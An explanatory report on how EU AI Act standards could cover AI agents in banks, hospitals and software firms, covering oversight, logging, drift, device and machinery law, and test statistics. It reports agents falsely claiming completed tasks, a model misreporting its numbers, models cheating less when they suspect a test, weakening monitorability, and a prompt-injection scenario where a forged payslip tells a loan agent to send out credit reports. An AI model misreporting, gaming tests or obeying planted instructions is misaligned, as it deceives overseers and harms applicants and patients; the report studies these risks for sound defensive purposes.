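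They also warn that a model could learn to evade oversight, because its training data contain many examples of people and organisations doing so and later training might accidentally reward it. Telling the model to respect oversight is therefore not enough, and the limits must lie outside the model. A red-teaming study they cite supports this. In it, deployed agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't completed. An overseer who read only the agents' reports would have missed these failures, so a hospital should check the order system directly.

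Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because people want agents to work largely alone. This conflict is serious for agents that handle thousands of cases a day, but less so for the hospital's agent, which only prepares orders for a prescriber to sign.

### Logs and personal data

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Nannini and colleagues want the provider to keep a record of each tool call and dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules. Without the dated copies, an investigator might know that the agent ordered the wrong dose in March but not which instructions it had at the time.

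Keeping these records can conflict with data protection law, because a loan agent's memory and logs contain information about applicants. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memories kept separate for different purposes and users, with strict time limits and a way to erase data. The vendor might therefore keep a record of each action and the version of the rules for years, but delete the payslip much sooner. Retention may also differ by sector, since a hospital may have to keep records that a bank should delete.

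The Spanish authority also gives a simple test for risk. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these:

- reading untrusted material
- accessing sensitive data
- acting on its own in ways that affect people

The bank's agent would combine all three if it sent letters without approval, since it reads documents from strangers, sees credit reports and writes to applicants. The hospital's agent would too if it placed orders itself after reading letters from outside clinics. The test can be applied to both agents without any knowledge of lending or medicine, which makes it a good candidate for a horizontal requirement.

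### Cybersecurity when the agent has tools

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because an attacker can get the model to ignore it. An agent that summarises email should have read-only access, so that it can't delete messages even if the model follows a malicious instruction.

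NIST's work on agent identity leads to much the same design and leaves the same gap, because an agent can do harm with permissions it needs. For example, a forged payslip might contain hidden instructions for the loan agent to send an applicant's credit report to another address. The agent may be permitted both to read the report and to write the letter. A fixed list of approved addresses would stop that attack, but not one that made the agent enter a false income. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey that found current defences don't prevent this kind of misuse of permissions.

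The EU is also writing cybersecurity standards under a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first appeared on 18 November 2026. The programme has 41 standards, arranged in three layers much like the machinery standards, and 26 of them cover particular products such as browsers and password managers. None covers agents, and the group writing the browser standard decided to exclude browsers with agent functions.

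A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, which saves duplicate work. But the general standards cover things like passwords, encryption and secure settings, and don't address malicious instructions hidden in a document. A vendor could follow them fully and still have an agent that is easy to hijack. The AI cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is supposed to cover this gap, but a different committee is writing it, and in April the two committees were not formally coordinating.

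### When is drift a substantial modification?

Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change can require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases, illustrated here with the loan agent:

| What changes | Example | Substantial modification? |
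|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested | The agent chooses a different tool from a documented list | No |
| The model learns from use | The vendor retrains the model on the bank's files | Possibly, if the assessment didn't cover it |
| Behaviour drifts without a plan | Stored notes gradually lead the agent to ask for more documents | Hard to tell |

The first case resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. A vendor could describe in advance how it will test a new version of its supplier's model and what results the version must achieve. But the vendor can plan only for changes that the supplier announces.

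Drift is harder because the law is written for changes that happen at an identifiable time, such as updates. In a hypothetical case, the loan agent asked for an unnecessary document in 4% of files during assessment, and the true rate is now 6%. A bank that reviews 50 files would expect three such requests instead of two and couldn't tell drift from chance. With 1,000 files, it would expect 60 instead of 40, a difference about three times the usual random variation. A large bank could detect the change within days, while a small one might need months, during which the agent could change again.

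A standard could require providers to set thresholds for such measures and reassess any agent that crosses one. Each sector would choose its own thresholds, because a small increase in wrong doses could kill people, while the same increase in unnecessary letters would only annoy them.

### Can every high-risk agent comply?

Nannini and colleagues make a strong claim, that providers cannot currently put high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. Their argument has four steps:

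1. A provider must show that its agent meets the Act's requirements and must keep monitoring it after sale.
2. The evidence from the conformity assessment covers only the behaviour assessed.
3. Some agents change in ways that the provider can't detect or trace.
4. The provider of such an agent can't show that its evidence still applies, so it can't show that the agent complies.

They called this "the current legal position" in April 2026, which was premature because the high-risk obligations were not due to apply until August. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so the argument is now a prediction about how the law will apply from those dates.

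The logic is sound, but it applies to fewer agents than it may seem, because a provider can prevent much of the drift by design. The bank's loan agent could run on a fixed version of the model, use a closed list of tools and clear its memory after each application. Clearing the memory would do little harm, because one applicant's file rarely helps with another's. A hospital agent benefits more from remembering a patient's history, but it could keep its notes in a dated file that staff can read and correct.

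It's also unclear how much tracing the law requires. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider needs a record of every proposed action, the level of oversight it received and any human decision. But Article 14 requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate, so a regulator might accept good sampling for low-risk actions. Nannini and colleagues also suggest a minimum approach of regular snapshots, monitoring and thresholds. They cite a study that found drift in multi-agent systems to be measurable, though it did not progress steadily. If drift can be measured, fewer agents have drift that can't be traced.

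The argument is strongest for a general assistant with a long memory, many tools and a model that its supplier can change without notice. An attacker might plant an instruction in that memory that takes effect only months later, and average error rates would probably not reveal it. Nannini and colleagues add that researchers have no validated way to evaluate drift in systems where several agents work together. Until they develop one, standards committees have no method to adopt, and a provider may have to keep such an assistant out of high-risk uses.

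Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act tacitly assumes an AI system with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined responsibilities, and that agents fit all three assumptions poorly. They also find that the Act does little about malicious use of agents, privacy when an agent moves between personal and professional settings, or fair access to agents' benefits. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models is much stronger on misuse. Better standards could help with boundaries and responsibilities, but they can't add duties the law doesn't contain. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents.

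### What notified bodies will assess

Most Annex III uses, including credit assessment, need no outside review, so the provider of the bank's agent would check its own work. Notified bodies matter more for regulated products such as medical devices. (The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, where sector law mostly governs AI.)

The amendment also added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define which kinds of AI a notified body may assess. "Agentic AI" falls under AIH 0401, a residual code for emerging technologies. The code is weak evidence of a body's competence with agents, because a body that holds it may have tested dozens of them or may mainly know some other new technology.

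The code describes a technology rather than a sector, which makes sense because testing whether an agent can exceed its permissions takes the same skills in any product. To judge the hospital's agent, the notified body would also need medical expertise. Until there is a separate code for agents or a standard for assessing them, a device maker would do well to ask a notified body which agents it has tested and how it tested their tools.

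After AI systems are sold, national market surveillance authorities supervise most of them, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to complicate this division and possibly delay intervention. If the hospital's agent started preparing wrong orders after a model update, the national authority might need test results from the model's developer, and the AI Office might need the hospital's logs.

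## Why did the EU move machinery to sector law but keep medical devices under both?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It leaves most requirements for AI in machines to machinery law, while AI in medical devices still has to meet both device law and the horizontal AI Act.

Politics probably explains much of the difference, since the Regulation itself gives little justification for it. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won its exemption after sustained pressure from Germany. However, MedTech Europe represents device makers, who asked for the same treatment and didn't get it, so it has a motive to blame lobbying.

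### Sections A and B

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A now has eleven laws, on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. Section B has the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to the sector laws. The EU expects those sector laws to include the Act's technical requirements "in due course".

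In either section, AI counts as high-risk only if the regulated product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The 2026 Regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". For example, an agent running a factory's packaging line is a safety component if it decides when a robot may restart after a worker has entered the robot's cage. It isn't one if it only chooses the order of jobs to save time, unless its failure would endanger someone.

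### How machinery law takes over

The change for machinery works in steps:

1. The Regulation took machinery out of Section A and added the 2023 Machinery Regulation to Section B.
2. The Commission must write delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. These will add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements.
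3. The additions must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act. These include its technical requirements, such as logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports.
4. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two.
5. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements start for Section A products.
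6. Until the Commission cites machinery standards for AI, a machine maker can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and get the presumption of conformity with the AI requirements in machinery law.

Because of the last step, moving machinery to sector law may change little at first. Separate AI standards for machinery are likely to take years, so in 2028 a robot maker will probably use the same logging standard as a medical device maker.

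The main danger is that the Commission will be late with its work on machinery, because high-risk AI in machines would then have to meet only the general requirements already in machinery law. If the Commission is late with its work on medical devices, the AI Act applies to them in full. Delay would therefore leave factory workers with less protection, while device makers would face extra paperwork. This is a realistic worry because the EU has already postponed the high-risk rules once, after standards and national authorities weren't ready in time.

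### The official reasons

EU laws begin with recitals, in which lawmakers explain the law's purpose. In recital 42, they justify the move by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, the "specific nature" of machinery and the need to simplify. But medical device makers also complain of overlaps, and the lawmakers don't explain in the recital what is special about machinery. In recital 37 of the same Regulation, they write that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", which, if true, means that machinery had no overlap to remove.

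The recitals omit some better arguments for treating machinery and medical devices differently. Machines mostly harm people by injuring them, which machinery law already covers, and machinery's layered standards could include AI requirements fairly easily. A diagnostic program can also harm people by missing a disease more often in one ethnic group than in another, and the AI Act's rules on data and bias address that directly. The EU was also already revising its device regulations, so lawmakers could decide later whether to move devices to sector law.

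### What two laws mean for a device maker

A medical device covered by both laws needs only one assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body that assesses the device also checks it against the Act's technical requirements and assesses the maker's quality management system. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that the 2026 changes don't alter this procedure.

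If the hospital's ordering agent counts as a device that needs outside review, it would go through a single assessment. The reviewer would ask how many wrong doses reach patients, and also what the agent logs and how a prescriber can stop it.

Finding a reviewer could be harder. Notified bodies for devices have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements start. Until then, they can assess AI under their existing status if national authorities have checked them against some of the AI Act's criteria on independence and competence. Team-NB expects designation to begin in early 2027 at the earliest, which leaves less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the devices. It predicts bottlenecks and says late standards will make each assessment more complex. Its members have an interest in simple designation rules, but they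 also have direct experience of how long the last round of designations took.

If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type before the requirements start, it can keep selling that type until it significantly changes the design. This works well for a scanner that stays the same for ten years, but it discourages updates to agents. A vendor that made its first sale in July 2028 might put off replacing an outdated model, even if the new one made fewer errors, because the change could trigger a full assessment.

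### The fight over medical devices

The European Commission made conflicting proposals on medical devices within a month. On 19 November 2025 it presented the Digital Omnibus, which kept devices directly under the AI Act and proposed only a delay, according to MedTech Europe. On 16 December it published COM(2025) 1023, a proposal to revise the EU's regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association's comment on the proposal, notes that Article 4 would also move both regulations to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would largely end the Act's direct application to devices.

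The European Parliament backed the move to Section B in its negotiating position of March 2026. Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, defends the vote on behalf of MedTech Europe. He stresses that Parliament kept the AI Act's safeguards and only wanted them assessed under the device system. He gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. Its maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat the work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

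Article 43(3) already combines the two procedures, which weakens that argument. The requirements themselves are still duplicated, so the maker has to read two laws, work out where their terms differ and show that one risk file satisfies both. This costs money, especially for a small company, but it is a smaller problem than the one Olbrechts describes.

Several German business groups made similar complaints about the device reform or the AI Act:

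- Bitkom's *Medical Device Regulation MDR IVDR*, from the digital industry's association, supports the move to Section B as a way to avoid double regulation.
- BVMed, which represents device makers, wants horizontal requirements legally integrated into device law.
- DIHK (2026), the chambers of commerce, sees the AI Act as a source of overlapping rules for software.

The groups' agreement is good evidence that companies find the combination burdensome. It is weaker evidence that patients would be equally safe without it, since the groups' members pay for compliance but don't suffer the injuries.

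The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep medical devices under both sets of requirements. A first attempt at a deal failed on 28 April (MedTech Europe, 2026), but the negotiators agreed on the night of 6 to 7 May, and the Council's position on devices prevailed. The best argument for that position is in recital 37, which lists risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders. Device regulators know how to judge a wrong dose, but hidden instructions in a referral letter are a newer problem for them and one that banks and software companies also face.

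Critics of Parliament's plan also feared a period in which neither law would clearly apply. Olbrechts calls this concern legitimate and wants the Commission to write the AI requirements into device law quickly, with clear dates. For patients, such a gap is a more serious problem than duplicate paperwork, which may delay useful devices, because the gap would let a badly tested device onto the market without anyone breaking a rule.

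### Would the requirements be the same in Section B?

Team-NB argues that the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do. In Section A the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and in Section B lawmakers would have moved them into the device regulations. The machinery changes make it possible to test this claim, because they list what the Commission has to carry over:

| Part of the AI Act | On the list for machinery law? |
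|---|---|
| Technical requirements, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity | Yes, where relevant |
| Quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale, incident reports | Yes, where relevant |
| Duties of companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system (Article 25) | No |
| Duties of organisations that use high-risk AI (Article 26) | No |

Team-NB is mostly right about the product itself. A robot and a medical device should both end up with logs, human oversight and protection against attack. Some protection may still be lost for machinery, because the Commission will add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law. A rule against biased training data, for example, might apply only where the bias could injure someone.

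The claim is much weaker for everyone other than the manufacturer. Article 25 requires a model supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The 2026 Regulation introduced fines for breaching this duty. The duty may be one of the Act's most useful provisions for agents built on another company's model, since US device makers and banks have struggled to negotiate such help. A robot maker could lose the benefit of this duty unless machinery law provides something similar, though it would still get the general documentation that the Act requires for general-purpose models.

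Moving medical devices to sector law could have carried over more of the Act. Olbrechts wants device law to reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, and Section 3 includes Articles 25 and 26. But he would put the requirements in an annex on device safety and performance. That annex lists what a device must do, so a rule that a hospital must assign trained staff to oversee its agent wouldn't fit naturally there.

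### Article 2(13) and equivalent protection

The May compromise gave device makers a smaller concession. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for Section A products on two conditions:

1. The sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question.
2. The limit doesn't reduce the overall level of protection that the AI Act provides.

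The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify the AI systems, the duties and the extent of each limit. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can fit the AI Act's requirements into their existing risk and quality systems.

For the hospital's agent, the Commission could reasonably excuse the vendor from parts of Articles 9 and 17, because device law already requires a quality system and a documented process for managing risk. That reasoning doesn't extend to the AI Act's logging duty, which has no clear counterpart in device law. The power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to remove a hospital's own duties as a user or the duty to report serious incidents.

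Deciding what counts as equivalent will be the hard part. Suppose a vendor's risk process keeps the agent's average error rate very low, but the agent errs twice as often for patients whose records are in a second language. Device law might look equivalent on safety if the Commission considered only the average. The second condition should prevent the Commission from setting aside the AI Act's data rules for that reason, but much will depend on who notices the difference in error rates.

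The timetable is also tight. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these acts, and either can extend that by three more. An act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the requirements start for devices. By then most makers would already have done the work the act was meant to save them.

### One standard and one application

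Article 40(2) of the AI Act now requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and the product laws together. A single standard on testing AI in medical devices could link each clause to both laws, so that one set of test results would support the presumption of conformity under both. Such a standard would be close to the sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose.

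The duty sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay", and it lets the standards bodies deliver something less than a harmonised standard, which wouldn't give a presumption of conformity. It also adds work for committees that are already late with the general AI standards. Even so, it is probably the most valuable of the new tools, because it deals with duplication in the tests and files that engineers work on.

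The Regulation also simplifies the designation of notified bodies. A body that assesses both devices and lifts needs to apply only once under the AI Act to be designated for both. It can also combine its AI Act application with the one under product law, but only if the product law allows this. The device regulations would therefore have to allow it before Team-NB's members could combine their applications.

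### The reform that could reverse the outcome

COM(2025) 1023 is still before the legislature, and MedTech Europe said on the day of the May deal that it would continue its campaign there. In September, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned against a "sector exit" for devices presented as cutting bureaucracy. The association represents testing organisations, which earn money from assessments, but it is right that the reform would reopen a decision Parliament and the Council had made only four months earlier.

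Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned that AI Act exemptions and fewer independent checks could create new risks. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had reported in November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a final text. Parliament favoured Section B in March, but the Council resisted it in May, so either outcome is plausible.

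The reform could reduce the AI Act's reach even if devices stay in Section A. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Bitkom also wants changes to Rule 11, which it says puts even low-risk software in too high a class. If an app dropped to a class that needs no notified body, it would no longer be high-risk under this part of the AI Act. That may be sensible for a diet tracker, but it would be much riskier for an agent whose maker calls it administrative support but whose users let it prepare drug orders.

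Moving medical devices to Section B would also undo some of the work now under way. Article 2(13) covers only Section A, so delegated acts for medical devices would lose their purpose, perhaps soon after the Commission had finished them. The duty to request joint standards covers both sections and would still apply. Until the reform is settled, a vendor that wants to sell the hospital's agent in Europe can't be sure which law will contain its AI requirements in August 2028. It can safely start on the logs, the controls on what the agent may do and the evidence that prescribers catch its mistakes, because it is likely to need all of these under either law.

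## How could the work be divided for one agent used in several sectors?

A vendor that sells one agent to a hospital, a bank and a software company would want to build and test the common parts once, then adjust the rest for each customer. The sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose would make this possible. Their paper covers European AI standards in general, so somebody still has to work out most of the details for agents.

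### Hooks for each sector to fill

Under this proposal, the committee that writes a horizontal standard decides how providers manage risk, which families of tests they run, what they log and how they present the evidence. The standard leaves out any number that depends on the sector and includes marked places, called hooks, where a sector committee can add its own conditions and pass marks.

A clinical committee would set the minimum sensitivity and specificity, as in the earlier triage example, and state the range of disease prevalence for which those figures hold. It would also require the program's confidence estimates to be accurate in every demographic group. For example, when the program is 80% confident in a diagnosis, it should be right about 80% of the time for both old and young patients. A profile for automated driving would link the same robustness tests to the safety and roadworthiness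 standards that car makers already follow.

Laboratories could then reuse their tools and skills across sectors, but they would need a way to compare results from systems that may answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want reproducibility to mean stable measurements within a stated range instead of identical outputs. For example, a laboratory might report that an agent completed 96% of its test tasks, plus or minus one percentage point, over five runs. The provider would also supply the software environment so other laboratories could repeat the test.

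Industries divided the work under IEC 61508 in a similar way, but the car industry's separate scale shows how easily a sector can lose the shared part. A sector profile should therefore add detail to the common scale without replacing it.

### Finance's version of NIST's framework

Finance already has a profile of this kind. In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a shared glossary. The framework adapts NIST's framework to the sector's operations, regulation and consumer protection, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help with using it, explains how it works in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026).

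The framework keeps NIST's four functions and their subdivisions and adds 230 control objectives. Of these, 81 come under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. A bank first answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. At the first stage 21 objectives apply, and at the last all 230 do. Each objective comes with five examples of controls and four of evidence.

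This is close to what Bisconti and Galisai have in mind, except that KPMG describes the objectives as policies, processes or operational steps, so they wouldn't limit how many wrong letters the bank's loan agent may send. Some of the objectives also aren't specific to finance. Under NIST's framework, an organisation should understand, manage and document its legal requirements for AI, and one of the finance objectives adds that it should build laws, contracts and sector rules into its policies and operations. A hospital could adopt that objective unchanged. If health authorities wrote their own profile, they would probably repeat it, so it belongs in the horizontal framework.

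The adoption stage also describes the whole bank, whereas the OCC suggests classifying each use by its consequences. The OCC's approach suits agents better, since a bank that uses AI everywhere will have some agents that can move money and many that only tidy documents. Its framework groups the sixteen control areas under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, none of which is specific to banking. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong payment is therefore an operational risk whether an agent or a clerk makes it.

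Like the OCC's framework, the finance profile doesn't bind banks. But in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen expects the profile to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations. A vendor that wants to sell to banks would therefore benefit from learning it.

NIST is also planning a single profile for all critical infrastructure, a US category that includes health care, finance and energy (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). The profile is meant to reconcile definitions across these sectors and help operators tell developers what they need. One example in the note is an agent that responds to cyberattacks within tested limits. The profile could hold requirements that hospitals and power companies share but most offices don't need, such as failing safely when part of the system breaks down. NIST's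 planned security overlays for agents could supply the underlying controls.

### Which layer for which requirement?

Nine requirements for an agent could be divided as follows:

| Requirement | Horizontal standard | Sector profile | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own identifier and short-lived credentials | Nothing | A stolen password works the same way everywhere |
| Permissions | Software outside the model enforces the limits | Which actions the agent may never take, and which need approval | Enforcement is a technical matter, but danger depends on the work |
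| Logging | What to record, and protection against tampering | How long to keep records and who may read them | Investigators need the same facts, but record-keeping laws differ |
| Test methods | Types of test, number of trials, how to report uncertainty | Realistic test cases | The statistics are the same, but a drug order is not a loan file |
| Incident reports | A common format and definitions | Severity scale, deadline and recipient | Authorities can add up reports only if the formats match |
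| Tolerable error | How to state a limit and check it | The limit itself | The harm from an error varies |
| Qualified human reviewer | The reviewer sees the evidence, has time to read it and can stop the agent | The reviewer's qualifications | A loan officer can't judge a dose |
| Evidence of benefit | Nothing | Whether the sector needs it, and which outcome counts | Only some sectors ask whether a product works before people use it |
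| Approval of changes | A rule for which changes call for a new test | Who approves the change | A new model affects every customer, but regulators' powers differ |

Seven of the nine requirements have a part in each layer. Committees would therefore have to split most requirements between the layers, which takes more coordination than assigning each whole requirement to one committee.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and with the stakes of the setting. Engineers can restrict access in much the same way in any setting, but only people who know the setting can judge the stakes.

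Logging should be mostly horizontal because an investigation usually starts with the same questions in every sector. Besides tool calls, Bisconti and Galisai want each record to include the inputs and outputs, the version of the model and the data it used, with times taken from synchronised clocks. If the clocks in the hospital's drug system and the vendor's harness differ by two minutes, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the prescriber signed before or after the agent changed the order.

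Responsibility for reporting incidents is harder to assign. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends working with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and none of these steps depends on the sector. But after its workshop on incidents, NIST listed the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. A sensible interim rule would have the hospital or bank, which sees the harm first, report to its own regulator, and have the vendor pass the report on to the model's developer.

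A good reason to require evidence of benefit in medicine is that a patient can't easily tell whether a tool helped her doctor. Some people would want the horizontal standard to require it too, because every buyer hopes that its agent is useful. But a software company that buys a useless agent loses its own money and can cancel the contract.

The common rule on changes might require a full test for a new model and a shorter test for new instructions. The hospital's vendor might also need the FDA to agree to the change, while the software company could let its head of engineering decide.

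### One test method, three pass marks

Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to complete a task, and each step fails with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step fails is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049, or about 4.9%.

An agent that handles 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 49 wrong. For it to get only one wrong a day, each step could fail no more than about once in 50,000 times.

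Testers can use a similar formula to work out how many trials they need. If an agent fails a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

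The three customers in the running example could all use this method. The limits and costs here are invented:

| Customer | What counts as a failure | Limit | Trials without a failure | Cost to run and check each trial | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | A code change that fails automatic tests | 1 in 100 | 300 | $1 | $300 |
| Bank | A letter that asks for the wrong document | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $4 | $12,000 |
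| Hospital | A wrong dose in a prepared order | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $10 | $3 million |

The hospital's test costs 10,000 times as much as the software company's, partly because a pharmacist has to check each order. If one committee set a single limit for everyone, the software company would never buy an agent under the hospital's limit, and patients would be in danger under the software company's.

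The hospital could spend less by using a separate program to stop some of the agent's wrong doses. If the program stops nine in ten, the agent needs to meet a limit of only 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials and $300,000 to show. The hospital would have to check that the program catches nine in ten of the errors this agent makes.

The horizontal standard also has to stop vendors from repeating a test until they pass. An agent that fails 1 task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If its vendor can run this test 14 times and report only the best result, the chance of passing at least once is about 51%. The standard should therefore require the vendor to report every run.

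A zero-failure test would also fail many good agents. An agent that fails only 1 task in 2,000, half the bank's limit, would pass 22% of the time. The standard could offer a longer test that allows one failure, which would take about 4,700 trials for the same limit. The vendor would have to choose between the two tests before starting.

### What the calculation assumes

If each step in the 50-step task fails 0.1% of the time, the whole task will fail at most 5% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Failures that tend to occur together would lower that rate, because they would affect fewer tasks. The bigger problem is that a step may fail more often in a long task than when tested alone, so testers should run whole tasks. For example, an agent that misreads a payslip at step 3 will use the wrong income at step 20.

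The trial counts, like the hospital's 30,000 test orders in the earlier example, also assume realistic cases, an unchanged agent and no attackers. The cases have to differ from one another, since the bank learns little about the next applicant from 3,000 near-copies of one loan file. The checkers also have to notice every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 trials with no recorded failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500.

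An agent's description of its own work can mislead whoever checks it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was faulty. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

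### Agents that suspect a test

The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. In the same post, peralice reports adding a line to a test that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It used one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, so these figures are not estimates for office work.

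But suppose the bank's agent made mistakes five times as often at work as in tests, which is roughly the ratio peralice found for shortcuts. The 3,000 trials would then rule out only error rates at work above 1 in 200. Running 300,000 trials wouldn't solve the problem, because each extra trial would have the same bias.

Nobody outside the developers can easily correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which an automated judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour, and a tester would need that estimate to adjust a pass mark.

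Monitoring agents at work complements testing, but it is also getting harder. Companies often have a second AI model check an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. The institute's December report, summarised in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), finds that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

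This makes the identity and permission requirements more important. A bank's payment system will refuse an agent without the right token whether or not the agent suspects a test. The standard should also make trials resemble real work as closely as possible. A customer could run the agent on real cases while staff keep doing the job and software holds back the agent's actions. The agent might still notice that its letters never go out, but this is better than an artificial test.

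Trials on real cases take time. A bank whose agent drafts 200 letters a day would have 3,000 after 15 days. A hospital with 1,000 orders a day would need 300 days to reach 300,000, and a clinic with 20 orders a day would need 41 years. The clinic has to rely on results from other customers, which the vendor can combine only if they all count failures the same way. The need to combine results is one of the best practical arguments for a common test method and report format, even though the pooled result would be weak evidence about the clinic's own tools and instructions.

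When nobody yet knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The hospital could start with drugs for which a wrong dose rarely does lasting damage.

### Gaps and double assessment

Splitting requirements between two committees creates gaps. Suppose the horizontal standard requires approval for "actions listed in the sector profile", and the health profile lists new orders and changed doses but omits cancellations. The agent could then cancel a patient's blood thinner without approval, and each committee would believe the other had dealt with cancellations. Bisconti and Galisai recommend cross-training and cooperation between authorities, which would help but depends on people remembering to ask.

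A firmer remedy is to require every profile to fill each hook or explain why it doesn't apply, and to set a strict default for anything the profile leaves out. In the example, an agent would by default need approval for any action it can't undo. If the profile left out such an action, staff would spend some time reviewing it, but the omission wouldn't put a patient at risk.

The opposite problem is that two assessors check the same thing. Suppose it costs $60,000 to assess the vendor's logs, logins and permissions, and another $40,000 per sector to assess what is specific to that sector. Separate assessments for the hospital and the bank would cost $200,000. If the bank's assessor accepted the common part of the hospital's assessment, the total would be $140,000.

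Assessors will accept each other's work only if they can see what it covered. Bisconti and Galisai propose a standard structure for the evidence, with tables that link each test report to the legal provisions it supports. They also want providers to list the functions and interactions that nobody has tested yet. The bank's assessor could then focus on those and repeat only a small sample of the existing tests. The law must also allow assessors to rely on each other's work. The EU already combines the two assessments for medical devices, and under Article 2(13) the Commission can remove some of the duplicate duties.

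### Editions out of step

A profile can become outdated when the documents it relies on change. The finance profile cites SR 11-7, which US regulators replaced about two months after the Treasury released the profile. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 of that framework, which underlies the profile, is also under revision. The OCC expects to update its own framework regularly, which is sensible for a fast-moving technology but means that a bank and its vendor may be working from different editions.

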